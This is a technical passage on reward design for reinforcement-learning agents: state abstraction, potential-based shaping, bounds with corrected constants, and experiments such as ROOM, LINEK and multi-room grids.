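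Next, the teacher replaces the original reward with the designed one inside the merged model. The constraints ensure that any policy optimal for the designed reward is also optimal for the original, so this step causes no loss in performance.

The proof then lifts the designed reward to the spread-out environment. Merging is exact there because all the states in a block have the same designed reward and the same transitions. The optimal policies in that environment are therefore the lifted policies, and the value of each wrong action is at least g below optimal. A deterministic policy that takes a wrong action in some state therefore loses at least g from that state.

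Finally, the proof replaces the spread-out transitions with the true ones. If the two differ by at most β, any policy's value changes by at most γβR_max/(1−γ)², and so does the best achievable value. A policy that is optimal under the true transitions therefore loses at most 2γβR_max/(1−γ)² in the spread-out environment. The spreading condition keeps this loss below g (except in the case of equality), so the policy cannot contain a wrong action.

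The action gap thus makes the approximate result exact. The agent's policy is close in value to the merged model's policy, and it also uses only actions that are optimal in the merged model. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing from seeing more detail than the teacher, as with the moisture sensor in the wet-floor example.

### Correcting the constant

The last multiplication in the proof, γε_T R_max/(2(1−γ)²) times 2/(1−γ), gives γε_T R_max/(1−γ)³, but the thesis mistakenly prints half of that. *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2020) states the same two steps as a lemma, and the larger figure follows from it.

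The comparison of Q-values assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so values span at most R_max/(1−γ). The general set-up of both the 2021 paper and the design constraints allows rewards from −R_max to R_max, which doubles the span. This doubles the transition term again, to 2γε_T R_max/(1−γ)³, four times the printed one.

| True rewards | Transition term at γ = 0.95, R_max = 10 | Largest possible loss | Bound empty from ε_T = |
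|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 38,000ε_T | 200 | 0.0053 |
| 0 to 10, corrected | 76,000ε_T | 200 | 0.0026 |
| −10 to 10, corrected | 152,000ε_T | 400 | 0.0026 |

The reward term is 800ε_R in every row. In both test problems described below, the true reward is never negative, so the middle row applies. The sharper bound of Paduraru and colleagues also works for this step and would reduce the middle row to 40ε_R + 3,800ε_T.

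### A condition that fails for perfect mergers

The spreading condition is a bigger problem than the constant. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 10 and an action gap of 0.5, it allows a summed difference of at most 0.0025 × 0.5/19, or about 0.00007.

In the hallway with its exit at the far end, merging each row loses nothing. If the hallway is ten cells wide, a step forward leads to one cell of the next row, while the spread-out version gives each of the ten cells a probability of 0.1. The summed difference is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, about 27,000 times the limit. Even with two cells per row, the difference is 1. Unless every block is a single state, the condition holds only if actions scatter the agent almost evenly over each block they lead to, which happens in few environments.

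The proof requires a stronger condition than necessary because it compares transitions state by state. Only the block the agent reaches should matter, since the designed reward is the same for every state in a block. A short argument, not in the thesis, confirms this.

Let q and v be the optimal Q-values and values for the designed reward in the merged model, and Q and V those for the lifted reward in the true environment. Let e be the largest difference between Q(s, a) and q(φ(s), a), where φ(s) is the block containing s. The immediate rewards are equal, so any difference comes from what follows:

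Q(s, a) − q(φ(s), a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − v(φ(s′))] + γ Σ [P(x′ | s, a) − P(x′ | φ(s), a)] v(x′)

The first sum runs over next states s′ and is at most e in size, because two sets of optimal values cannot differ by more than their Q-values do. The second sum runs over blocks x′. Each state's probabilities of reaching the blocks lie within ε_T of the block's average, and no value is larger in size than R_max/(1−γ), so this sum is at most ε_T R_max/(1−γ). Therefore

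e ≤ γe + γε_T R_max/(1−γ), which gives e ≤ γε_T R_max/(1−γ)²

In the merged model, the best action beats every wrong one by at least g. Moving to the true environment shifts each Q-value by at most e, so the lead is still at least g − 2e. This is positive if

ε_T < (1−γ)² g / (2γR_max)

Every optimal action under the lifted reward is then optimal in the merged model, and the first step of the proof bounds the loss as before. The threshold is the same, but it now applies to the ε_T of the similarity condition, and the spreading condition is no longer needed. In the hallway ε_T is zero, so the guarantee holds. The argument also covers agents that stop learning early, because a deterministic policy that loses less than g − 2e under the lifted reward cannot contain a wrong action.

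The threshold is still very low. If a step forward fails 1% more often in one cell of a row than in the others, ε_T is 0.02, about 300 times too large. Part of the strictness comes from the worst-case value of R_max/(1−γ), which allows for the maximum reward at every step. If the designed values v all lie in a range of width W, the same argument gives

ε_T < (1−γ) g / (γW)

In the worst case, W = 400, the threshold is again 0.00007. If the agent's total reward is always between 0 and 10, W is 10 and the threshold rises to 0.0026. A teacher can read both g and W from the merged model before any agent starts to learn.

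The teacher can also change g and W, because here they depend on the designed reward. In the extreme case, the designed reward is 0 for every action that is best in the merged model, and every other action gets a negative reward equal to the amount its Q-value falls below the best. (Potential-based shaping with the merged model's optimal values produces this reward.) The best achievable value is then 0 in every block, so W is 0 and no transition error can change the outcome. An agent that always takes the merged model's best actions earns 0, and any other action earns a negative reward that no later reward can offset. This reward is hard to read because it is non-zero almost everywhere. It also leads the agent to follow the merged model's policy exactly, even when that policy is bad.

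### ROOM: testing the design step

ROOM is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. Moving right from the top-right corner earns 10, the only reward, and ends the episode. One move in ten goes in a direction the agent did not choose, and γ is 0.95. Devidze and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on various rewards, in episodes of at most 50 steps, and scored them with the original reward. They did not merge any states here, so the experiment tests the design constraints but not the lifting.

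For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand, as a practitioner might. They ranked the cells by apparent importance, with the four doorways just below the goal and the room centres next. In each of the top five cells besides the goal, they gave +1 for a best action and −1 for any other action. The thesis reports the average number of episodes, over 40 runs, that the agents needed to reach a given share of the total expected reward.

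| Reward | States with a non-zero reward | Episodes to 25% | To 75% | To 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made | 6 | 1,010 | never | never |
| Designed, on the hand-picked cells | 6 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Designed, three cells chosen by the program | 4 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Designed, five cells chosen by the program | 6 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| Designed, no limit on cells | 49 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
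| Potential-based shaping with the true optimal values | 49 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The hand-made reward fails although every +1 marks a truly optimal action. Devidze attributes this to the familiar "reward bugs" of hand-written subgoals. The bug here seems to be a loop in which an agent steps through a doorway for +1, steps back for nothing, and repeats. Ignoring misfired moves, +1 at every second step is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the 10 for reaching the goal. In the worst state, a policy that is optimal for this reward takes an action whose true Q-value is 4.84 below the best.

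The designed reward for the same cells removes this fault, since the constraints account for everything that follows from each action. Agents still need 14,252 episodes to reach 95%, but only 822 when the program chooses five cells itself. The constraints keep a reward safe, but how fast agents learn from it depends heavily on where the rewards are placed.

The rewards in the table that lead to the fastest learning require a teacher who has already solved the task. Potential-based shaping with the true optimal values gives the best action in each state the highest immediate reward, so the agent has little left to learn. Learning is somewhat slower with the sparse designed rewards, but they are readable.

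In ROOM, the smallest action gap under the original reward is only 0.0009. If a teacher merged states here and found a gap of that size in the merged model, the threshold for ε_T would be about one ten-millionth. But a mistake that loses 0.0009 hardly matters, so a teacher could instead accept any action within 0.01 of the best, losing at most 0.2 in total, and require a margin only over worse actions. Alternatively, the design can widen the gaps. With no limit on the number of cells, the smallest gap under the designed reward is 1.51, about 1,700 times the original.

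### LINEK: learning when the condition fails

In the second task, LINEK, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, reach the stretch between 0.9 and 1, and then move right for a reward of 10. Each move covers 0.075, plus or minus 0.01, and a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. Devidze and colleagues divided the line into blocks 0.05 wide. An abstract state records the agent's block and whether it has the key, which gives 40 states. They designed rewards on this model and lifted them to the full environment.

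The merged states differ greatly in where a move takes them. In the block from 0.20 to 0.25, a move right from the left edge lands between 0.265 and 0.285, in the next block. The same move from the right edge lands between about 0.315 and 0.335, one block further on. When the move goes as intended, the two edge states never reach the same block, so ε_T is at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. No action gap under the original reward can exceed 10 in this task, so the threshold in the theorem is at most 0.0013. LINEK's ε_T is more than a thousand times that. The block-by-block version with the same threshold fails too, because the same move takes merged states to different blocks.

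The agents still learned from the rewards designed on the merged model. Q-learning improved substantially with them, whether the agent divided the line into steps of 0.01 or 0.005, but made no progress with the original reward. Devidze also trained a neural network that received the exact location, and the designed rewards helped it almost as much. The theory does not guarantee success for the network, since a network may be unable to represent the policy that the reward favours.

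The reward probably succeeds because of the task's layout. The key and goal areas begin and end at block boundaries, so whether the agent can pick up the key or finish is the same for every state in a block. States in a block differ only in how many blocks a move crosses. From an evenly weighted block, a move right advances one block half the time and two blocks the other half, which averages to the correct distance of 0.075. The best direction depends only on whether the agent has the key and which side of the key it is on. An error of one block in the landing point therefore doesn't change the best action, although it is very large by the theorem's measure.

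LINEK doesn't meet the theorem's sufficient condition, so the agents' success there neither contradicts nor supports the theorem, and the theorem doesn't explain it. There is a partial explanation for one of the tested rewards, the lifted version of the reward that penalises each action by its shortfall in the merged model. Its optimal policies copy the merged model's policy regardless of the transitions. The sparse reward, which has five rewarded blocks besides the goal, doesn't guarantee this.

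The test was also fairly gentle, because no block straddled the edge of the key area. Such a block would have merged places where picking up the key works with places where it doesn't. The published learning curves show a large gain over an agent that learned nothing, but they do not measure how far the final policies fell short of optimal. LINEK is evidence that the pipeline can work far outside its guarantee, but we will have little indication of how often it does until someone varies the block boundaries and measures that shortfall.

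### Changing the transitions as well

A teacher who controls a simulator can change its transitions as well as its reward. Kamalaruban and colleagues propose environment shaping, in which the agent trains in an altered environment and then acts in the original one. The teacher supplies an abstraction and a target policy for its blocks. The teacher then changes an averaged model as little as possible until the target policy is the only optimal one and its actions beat all others by a chosen margin δ. The training environment takes its rewards from this modified model and uses spread-out transitions, so an agent that steps forward in the hallway lands on a random cell of the next row.

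The merger is exact in this training environment by construction, so the guarantee needs no condition on the true transitions. If the lifted target policy loses at most ε_V in the original environment, and the agent learns a policy within ε_opt of the best in the training environment, the main theorem states that

value loss in the original environment ≤ ε_V + (R_max/(1−γ)) × (ε_opt/δ)

Unlike the theorem in the thesis, this one covers agents that have not finished learning. A policy within ε_opt of the best can choose non-target actions with probability at most ε_opt/δ in any state, because each such choice adds at least δ to the loss. A deterministic policy with a loss below δ must therefore be exactly the target policy, a fact used in the thesis's proof.

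For randomised policies, the formula lacks a factor of 1/(1−γ). The formula relies on a lemma that bounds the difference in value between two policies by R_max/(1−γ) times the summed difference in their action probabilities. Suppose γ = 0.95 and an agent earns 1 per step. If it instead has a 5% chance at each step of choosing an action that earns nothing and ends all further rewards, its value falls from 20 to about 9.7, but the lemma's bound on the fall is only 2. With the factor restored, the second term of the theorem is R_max ε_opt/((1−γ)²δ). For the same γ, with R_max = 10, δ = 0.5 and ε_opt = 0.01, this term is 80 instead of 4, and the largest possible value is 200. An agent that still explores at random therefore has a much weaker guarantee than the one in the printed theorem.

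If the transitions are fixed, the teacher can shape only the reward, and the same theory then adds 2γβR/(1−γ)² to ε_opt, where β is the summed difference between the true and spread-out transitions and R is the largest designed reward. For the ten-cell hallway with R = 10, this adds 13,680, so this version has the same flaw as the spreading condition. The teacher can instead keep the original reward and change only the transitions. If the original and designed rewards differ by at most b, this adds 2b/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.95 is only 0.4 for a difference of 0.01. Changing only the transitions helps only if the original reward already nearly favours the target policy in the shaped model.

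The main experiment used a game on a row of 15 cells. The agent starts at one end. A star at the other end gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. A "plus" four cells from the start gives 0.04 and reappears after the agent collects it, and a dot at a random position gives either 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The game lasts at most 30 steps, and γ is 0.99. The game has 15⁴ = 50,625 possible states, but the abstraction keeps only the positions of the agent and the star, which leaves 225. The target policy was to head straight for the star. Kamalaruban and colleagues changed only the rewards of the averaged model to make this policy optimal there.

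The agents were small neural networks trained with a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network directly towards actions that earned more reward. Over 30 runs, agents trained on the original game tended to settle for something nearby, such as the plus. Agents trained in the shaped environment did better than both these and agents trained with potential-based shaping, where the potential came from an imperfectly trained policy and noisy estimates of its value. The same paper repeats the comparison on a game of catching falling objects, where the abstraction reduces 72,000 states to 1,200.

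The target policy in the first game may not be optimal. The description suggests that the agent can collect the plus again each time it steps away and returns. If so, it can collect the plus nine times and still reach the star on the last step. Ignoring misfired moves, this earns about 1.07 after discounting, against 0.92 for going straight to the star. The target policy would then have an ε_V of about 0.15, because the abstraction leaves out the plus and the teacher assumed that it didn't matter. A larger margin δ would not correct this, since it only strengthens the agent's incentive to follow the policy that the teacher chose.

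## Using the simplified model's solution to guide learning without changing the goal

In the wet-floor example, the robot sped across the water because the lifted reward had replaced the true one. A designer who can measure the true reward during training doesn't have to replace it. The robot can still lose 5 for each skid while receiving an extra reward, computed from the simplified model's solution, that guides it roughly where to go. But the extra reward needs a particular form, or the robot can end up getting more reward from collecting it than from doing the task.

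*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how this went wrong when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution, from 1999, is to charge the agent for going back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

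F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen illustrates this with an undiscounted example in which a row of four states leads to a goal. The states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so each forward step between them adds 3 to the reward and each backward step subtracts 3. Going back and forth therefore earns no extra reward.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

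Every state between the first and the last contributes its potential twice, with the same discount: once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, and the sum shrinks to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, Φ is bounded and the run never ends, the first term fades to zero. What remains depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every possible run, so it also holds on average when transitions are random. For every policy π, then,

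value of π with the extra reward = V^π(s₀) − Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so the ranking of policies and each policy's gap to the best one stay the same. A policy that falls 0.3 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.3 short under the true reward. Shaping therefore passes even the strict ranking test of Skalse and colleagues, which almost every simplification of a reward fails.

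The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate, and Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that Φ may even change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on both results to keep improving the potential while the agent learns. However, Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of F preserves the optimal policy in every environment, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. A designer who wants another form needs to know something about the transitions and rewards.

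### Where episodes end

Training is usually split into episodes that end at a goal, at a failure or when time runs out. The leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) then doesn't decay to zero, and it depends on the agent's final state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, but the designer has mistakenly given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the first state whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

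Grześ also applies this rule to time limits. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the usual potential at the time limit and accept a small error. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

How long must episodes be for such an error to be harmless? Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the best policy stays the best if the number of steps exceeds

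log_γ [ d / (Φ_max + R_max/(1−γ)) ]

where d is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies, Φ_max the largest potential and R_max the largest reward. At γ = 0.95, with rewards up to 1 and potentials up to 20, a difference of 0.1 requires 117 steps and a difference of 0.001 requires 207.

### Why a bad abstraction costs time

In 2003 Wiewiora showed that Q-learning with a potential makes the same updates as ordinary Q-learning that starts with Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. The simplified model therefore provides an initial guess, which the agent gradually replaces as it gains experience.

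In planning, even a very poor guess adds relatively little computation. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that repeatedly updates every state's value, shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ in each sweep. At γ = 0.95, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 104 sweeps from an error of 20, 59 if Φ is within 2 of the true values, and 149 if Φ is wrong by 200. A poor guess can slow an agent that learns by trial and error far more, because it also affects which states the agent visits. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by drawing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

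Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of a crude potential on a 9 × 9 grid with a line of lava that had a single gap. The agent saw only a small patch around itself, but the potential was computed from the full map. One version of the potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. Over ten runs per condition, agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line potential or no shaping. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

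These deaths are partly a side effect of the rule for final states. The potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava, as a final state, also has potential 0. Halfway along, a step into the lava earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The bonuses sum to the same total over a whole episode either way, so dying is never optimal, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. The theorem covers only the policy the agent should end up with, so it doesn't prevent deaths during training, which matters if the agent trains on a physical robot.

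An accurate potential doesn't guarantee success either. When the designers replaced the lava with a wall and gave the agent a 5 × 5 view, the agent got stuck in loops and never learned the task in some runs with the shortest-path potential. Still, the potential-based form was much safer than a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with that bonus.

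### How averaging brings the model's errors back

F depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Many programs, however, store rewards in a table with one entry for each state and action. To fit the extra reward into such a table, a designer might average it in advance over the next states that the simplified model predicts:

F̄(s, a) = γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here P̂ stands for the model's transition probabilities. If they are correct, averaging does no harm, because the agent receives the same amount in expectation. If the true probabilities are P, every step carries an error of

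γ Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

This is γ times the model's error in predicting the next state's potential. The terms no longer cancel, because one step adds the potential of the state the model predicted and the next step subtracts the potential of the state the agent actually reached.

A transition error of 0.01 shifts the average of Φ by at most 0.01 times its range. If Φ ranges over 20 and γ is 0.95, the discounted shift can reach 0.95 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.19 per step. Over an effective horizon of 20 steps, this adds up to 3.8 for one policy, or 7.6 when comparing two policies whose errors have opposite signs.

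A larger misprediction can lead to behaviour that fails at the task. Suppose a robot stands at a locked door that is open in the model. The potential is 10 on the robot's side and 11 on the other, and the true reward for pushing the door is 0. The averaged term gives 0.95 × 11 − 10 = 0.45 for every push, so pushing forever is worth 9. A detour with a true value of V is worth V − 10 after shaping, if the model predicts it correctly. The robot therefore prefers to push the locked door unless V is more than 19, when the maximum possible is 20. With the correct term, each push gives 0.95 × 10 − 10 = −0.5, so pushing forever is worth −10 and any detour with a positive true value is better.

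The shortfall penalty used in LINEK adds such an averaged shaping term to the merged model's reward. Its Φ is the merged model's optimal values, so the penalty trains the agent to follow that model's optimal policy. If the designer instead uses the same Φ to add a shaping term to the true reward, computed from the states the agent actually reaches, the optimal policy in the true environment stays optimal.

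The error is easy to avoid. The program looks up Φ for the observed next state and ensures that the amount it adds on arrival matches the amount it subtracts on departure. This requires identifying the block the agent has reached, but not the model's transition probabilities.

### Taking the potential from an abstract model

The ideal potential is the true optimal value function, which gave the fastest learning in ROOM, but a designer who knows it has already solved the task. The practical substitute is to solve a small abstract model and give each true state the optimal value of its block:

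Φ(s) = V̄\*(φ(s))

In *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, Marthi (2007) describes an early version of this approach, a program that learns a shaped reward from a given set of state abstractions and temporally extended actions. Marthi reports significantly faster learning in experiments. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this work established that a program could compute the potential, which designers had previously written by hand. Grześ and Kudenko's 2010 agent learns the abstract values during training instead of computing them beforehand.

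Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, stack several models. For a robot, the top model might contain only rooms and their connections, the middle one grid cells, and the bottom one continuous positions and speeds. Training starts at the top, and the values learned at each level become the potential for the level below. The designer supplies a map from the states of each model to those of the next, but doesn't have to match their actions, so "leave the room" at the top needs no translation into wheel movements.

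They deliberately break Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero at the end of every episode. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Under the rule, all episodes from the same start that miss the goal have the same total return, however close the agent came. If the final state keeps its potential, an episode that ends nearer the goal has a higher return, and this difference guides exploration throughout training.

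The drawback is what they call a biased MDP, whose best policy may not be the best one for the task. For example, with γ = 0.98 and a limit of 70 steps, an agent might choose between two options. It can take a risky route that reaches the goal on step 60 half the time and otherwise ends in a pit with potential 0, or it can wait next to the goal, at potential 0.9, until time runs out. The true value of the risky route is about 0.15, and the true value of waiting is 0. But the leftover term adds 0.98⁷⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.22, to waiting, which makes it the better choice in the biased MDP.

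Cipollone and colleagues therefore train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the second receives only the true rewards and provides the final policy. The second learner must use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. It converges to the true optimum, however bad the abstraction, as long as the first learner keeps trying every action in every state.

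Canonaco and colleagues object that two learners double the computation. They prove that in tasks with a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit, so one learner should be enough. The goal states must have equal potentials, or Grześ's example applies again. On a map with eight rooms, their single learner did better than the pair. But the theorem doesn't cover the choice between waiting and the risky route, because neither policy is certain to reach the goal in time. A single learner is a reasonable choice when good policies finish well within the limit, and a second one is worth the extra computation when they often don't.

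### How good the abstraction has to be

A second learner guarantees the right answer eventually, but the speed depends on whether the first one explores useful places. Cipollone and colleagues measure this by the exploration loss, which is the value lost, in the worst starting state, by running the biased process's best policy in the true environment. For tasks that pay 1 on reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, they prove that

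exploration loss ≤ 2|S̄|(ε + γν)/(1−γ)²

- |S̄| is the number of abstract states.
- γ is the discount factor of the true environment.
- ε compares the truly best policy with the biased process's best policy. For any starting state, number of steps k and other block, their probabilities of staying in the current block for k steps and then moving to that other block differ by at most ε.
- ν measures how much the entrance to a block matters. All the states through which the agent can enter one block from another have true optimal values within ν of a common number.

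If each pair of neighbouring rooms shares a single doorway, ν is zero, no matter how much values differ inside a room. This condition is much weaker than the ones for merged states, which required all the states in a block to be alike.

As in the earlier bounds, the constants are discouragingly large. With eight rooms and γ = 0.98, the bound is 40,000ε + 39,200ν, while no policy can be worth more than 1. The coefficient of ν is larger than necessary because the proof counts an error of up to ν for every possible exit and every possible exit time. The agent leaves a block at most once per visit, so the probabilities of all these exits sum to at most 1. Using this in the same proof reduces the term to 2γν/(1−γ), or 98ν. The ε term remains, and calculating ε requires knowing the true optimal policy. The theorem is more useful for deciding where to draw block boundaries than for certifying a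 finished abstraction.

In the experiments, the shaped agent did well despite the weak bound. Moves failed 4% of the time, and each result averages ten runs. On a map with four rooms, every method learned the task fairly easily. With eight rooms and at most 70 steps per episode, ordinary Q-learning failed to converge in 300,000 steps. The shaped agent converged steadily, and faster than Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm with a proven limit on its learning time. When Cipollone and colleagues set the final potentials to zero, learning slowed noticeably.

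They also tested false abstractions of the eight rooms. One contained a nonexistent passage to the goal, and another added a second false passage. Learning was slower with more errors, but the agent still found the desired policy and did better than with uninformed exploration.

In the paper's hardest task, a robot had to visit two rooms in order and interact with the person inside if the door was open. The robot's position, heading and speed were continuous, and it learned with a neural network. Shaping from a grid model gave useful guidance where rewards were extremely rare. However, the published curve for the shaped agent, an average of five runs, shows the learner with the shaped rewards, while the convergence guarantee applies to the second learner. The experiment is therefore evidence that the guidance helps a neural network, but it doesn't test whether the second learner removes the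 bias.

### Abstractions that set subgoals

A potential indicates how promising a state is. An abstract plan also specifies where to go next, and two papers from 2025 use this information.

*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) assumes that an expert can supply an abstract model of each task and a map from true to abstract states. A planner finds the lowest-cost path through the abstract model and gives the agent the next abstract state on that path as a subgoal. If the agent strays from the path, the planner finds a new one. The agent learns a single policy, which takes the subgoal as an extra input, and receives a potential-based reward computed from the remaining path cost.

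The agent can ignore the subgoal, so adding it doesn't rule out any policy. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that the result is optimal in the limit if the learning algorithm converges. To show that shaping is harmless, they rely on a theorem by Canonaco and colleagues that covers policies that reach the goal in time. In tasks where episodes can also end in lava, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero there too.

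The experiments trained agents to move and drag objects in continuous versions of grid worlds, and compared two abstractions. The fine one kept every grid cell, while the coarse one kept only rooms, doors and which objects were near each other. Each training result is an average of five runs.

With the fine abstraction, agents trained on layouts with at most one wall succeeded more than 90% of the time in mazes with two or three walls, without further training. In a delivery task, agents trained on red and blue objects succeeded 60% of the time with green and yellow ones. The coarse abstraction worked well when the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, but poorly in a U-shaped maze and the lava task. Both have only one room, so the coarse plan contained almost no intermediate steps.

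Shaping without subgoals matched the full method in the U-shaped maze and came close in the key task. It struggled when the layout changed between episodes, even though the rewards were the same. A potential helps an agent learn one task, but a subgoal also gives the policy information about the new layout as input.

Mistakes in the abstraction can do more short-term harm here. In a simple version of the grid, a locked door occupied a whole cell, and the abstract state didn't include which side of the door the agent was on, so the planner could set an impossible subgoal. Jewett and Saisubramanian fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

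Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, require more of the abstraction and obtain a different kind of guarantee. Their agent learns a separate routine for crossing each block, and the abstract plan strings these routines together. An abstraction is realizable if, for every abstract action, some routine delivers nearly what the abstract model promises from every state where the agent can enter the block. Its discounted probability of leaving for each neighbouring block may fall short by at most β, and the reward it collects inside the block by at most α, with both shortfalls multiplied by 1−γ. The abstraction must also be admissible, which means that it never promises less than some routine could achieve. The best abstract plan then gives a policy in the true environment with

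value loss ≤ α/(1−γ)² + β|S̄|/((1−γ)²(1−γ̄))

where γ̄ is the discount factor of the abstract model.

The paper's example shows how hard this can be to satisfy. At γ = 0.95, crossing a certain block takes 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another, so the discounted probabilities of leaving are 0.57 and 0.34. An admissible model must assign a value of at least 0.57, so it overestimates by 0.23 at the far entrance. (The example omits the factor of 1−γ in the definition. Including it gives a β of about 0.011.) With three blocks and the same discount factor in both models, the bound is then about 270, far above the largest possible value of 20. The abstract model can depend on which block the agent came from, which solves the problem if the two entrances lead from different blocks, but not if they lead from the same one.

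RARL, the algorithm in the same paper, learns the routines one at a time. For each abstract action, it looks for the routine that collects the most reward while leaving for the right blocks with the required probabilities. If the routine collects less reward than the abstract model predicted, RARL lowers the model's reward for that action and plans again. This can correct overestimated rewards, but not wrong transitions or a bad choice of blocks.

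The main theorem guarantees near-optimal behaviour in all but a limited number of episodes, and this limit grows polynomially with the number of blocks and abstract actions. It assumes that the abstraction is admissible and its transitions are realizable, that the algorithm for learning each routine is reliable, and that old routines keep working as the agent adds new ones. The paper contains no experiments. Unlike with shaping, a mistaken abstraction can permanently limit how good the final policy is, but the theorem limits the number of poor episodes, which the shaping theorem doesn't do.

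### The true reward has to be available

Jewett and Saisubramanian suggest that experts can also use an abstraction to express preferences that the task's reward omits, but their own optimality result limits this. If an expert penalises a path past the glassware in the abstract model, the potential discourages the agent from taking it early in training. If the true reward doesn't penalise broken glass, though, the best policy stays the same, and an agent that trains for long enough will take the path if it is quicker.

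Shaping is safe because its extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, but this also means it can't specify a goal. Without a true reward, all policies would tie. If the designer adds shaping to a flawed reward, the agent learns the flawed goal faster. Alice's robot would still drive into the lava, because her written reward has no penalty for it and any penalty added through Φ would cancel out.

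The designer therefore needs a way to score the agent's behaviour correctly throughout training. This is easy when the task is to reach a marked cell, but much harder when the score depends on a person's judgement or on damage that appears months later. In those cases the designer has to train on a model's predictions or an approximate reward, and errors in either can change which policy is best.

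## What goes wrong when the simplified model mispredicts consequences

Suppose the reward is exactly right and only the model's transitions are wrong. A robot earns 1 for reaching a goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. One path takes 10 steps along the edge of a drop, and another takes 14 steps well away from it. The designer's simulator contains no slips, so the short path has a value of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, the safe path has a value of 0.95¹⁴, or 0.488, and a robot trained there learns to take the short path. On the real floor, the robot has a 5% chance of falling at every step beside the drop, and a fall ends the run with no reward. The short path's true value is therefore (0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰, or 0.358, about 0.13 less than the safe path's.

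A smaller error would also have led to the wrong choice. The safe path is better once the chance of falling exceeds about 2% per step, because the risk over ten steps is then about 18%.

If the designer transferred only the reward, the robot would find the safe path when it learned again on the real floor, because the reward is correct. Problems arise when the policy also comes from the model. Designers often train policies in a model because practice falls are expensive, and some agents plan with a learned model every time they act.

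### How far a wrong model can misjudge a policy

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the true environment. They needed it for an exploring agent that builds a model from experience and must determine when the model is accurate enough to plan with. Their version assumes that every transition probability and reward is correct to within some α. The proof sets aside the runs that use a very unlikely transition, then shows that each remaining run has almost the same probability in the model as in the true environment. For 1,000 states, γ = 0.95 and a permitted error of 1 in value, the proof requires an α below 10⁻¹⁴.

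Later versions measure the total error over all next states, so the number of states no longer appears. Let δ be the transition error, the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state probabilities for any state and action. Let h be the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and let e be the model's largest error in the value of any single policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in the model as in the true environment.

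Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce the usual proof, which looks one step ahead. A wrong prediction moves a probability of at most δ from some next states to others. No two states differ in value by more than h, so this costs at most γδh. The model also misjudges the values of the next states themselves, which adds at most γe. So e ≤ γδh + γe, and solving for e gives

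e ≤ γδh/(1−γ) = h(h−1)δ

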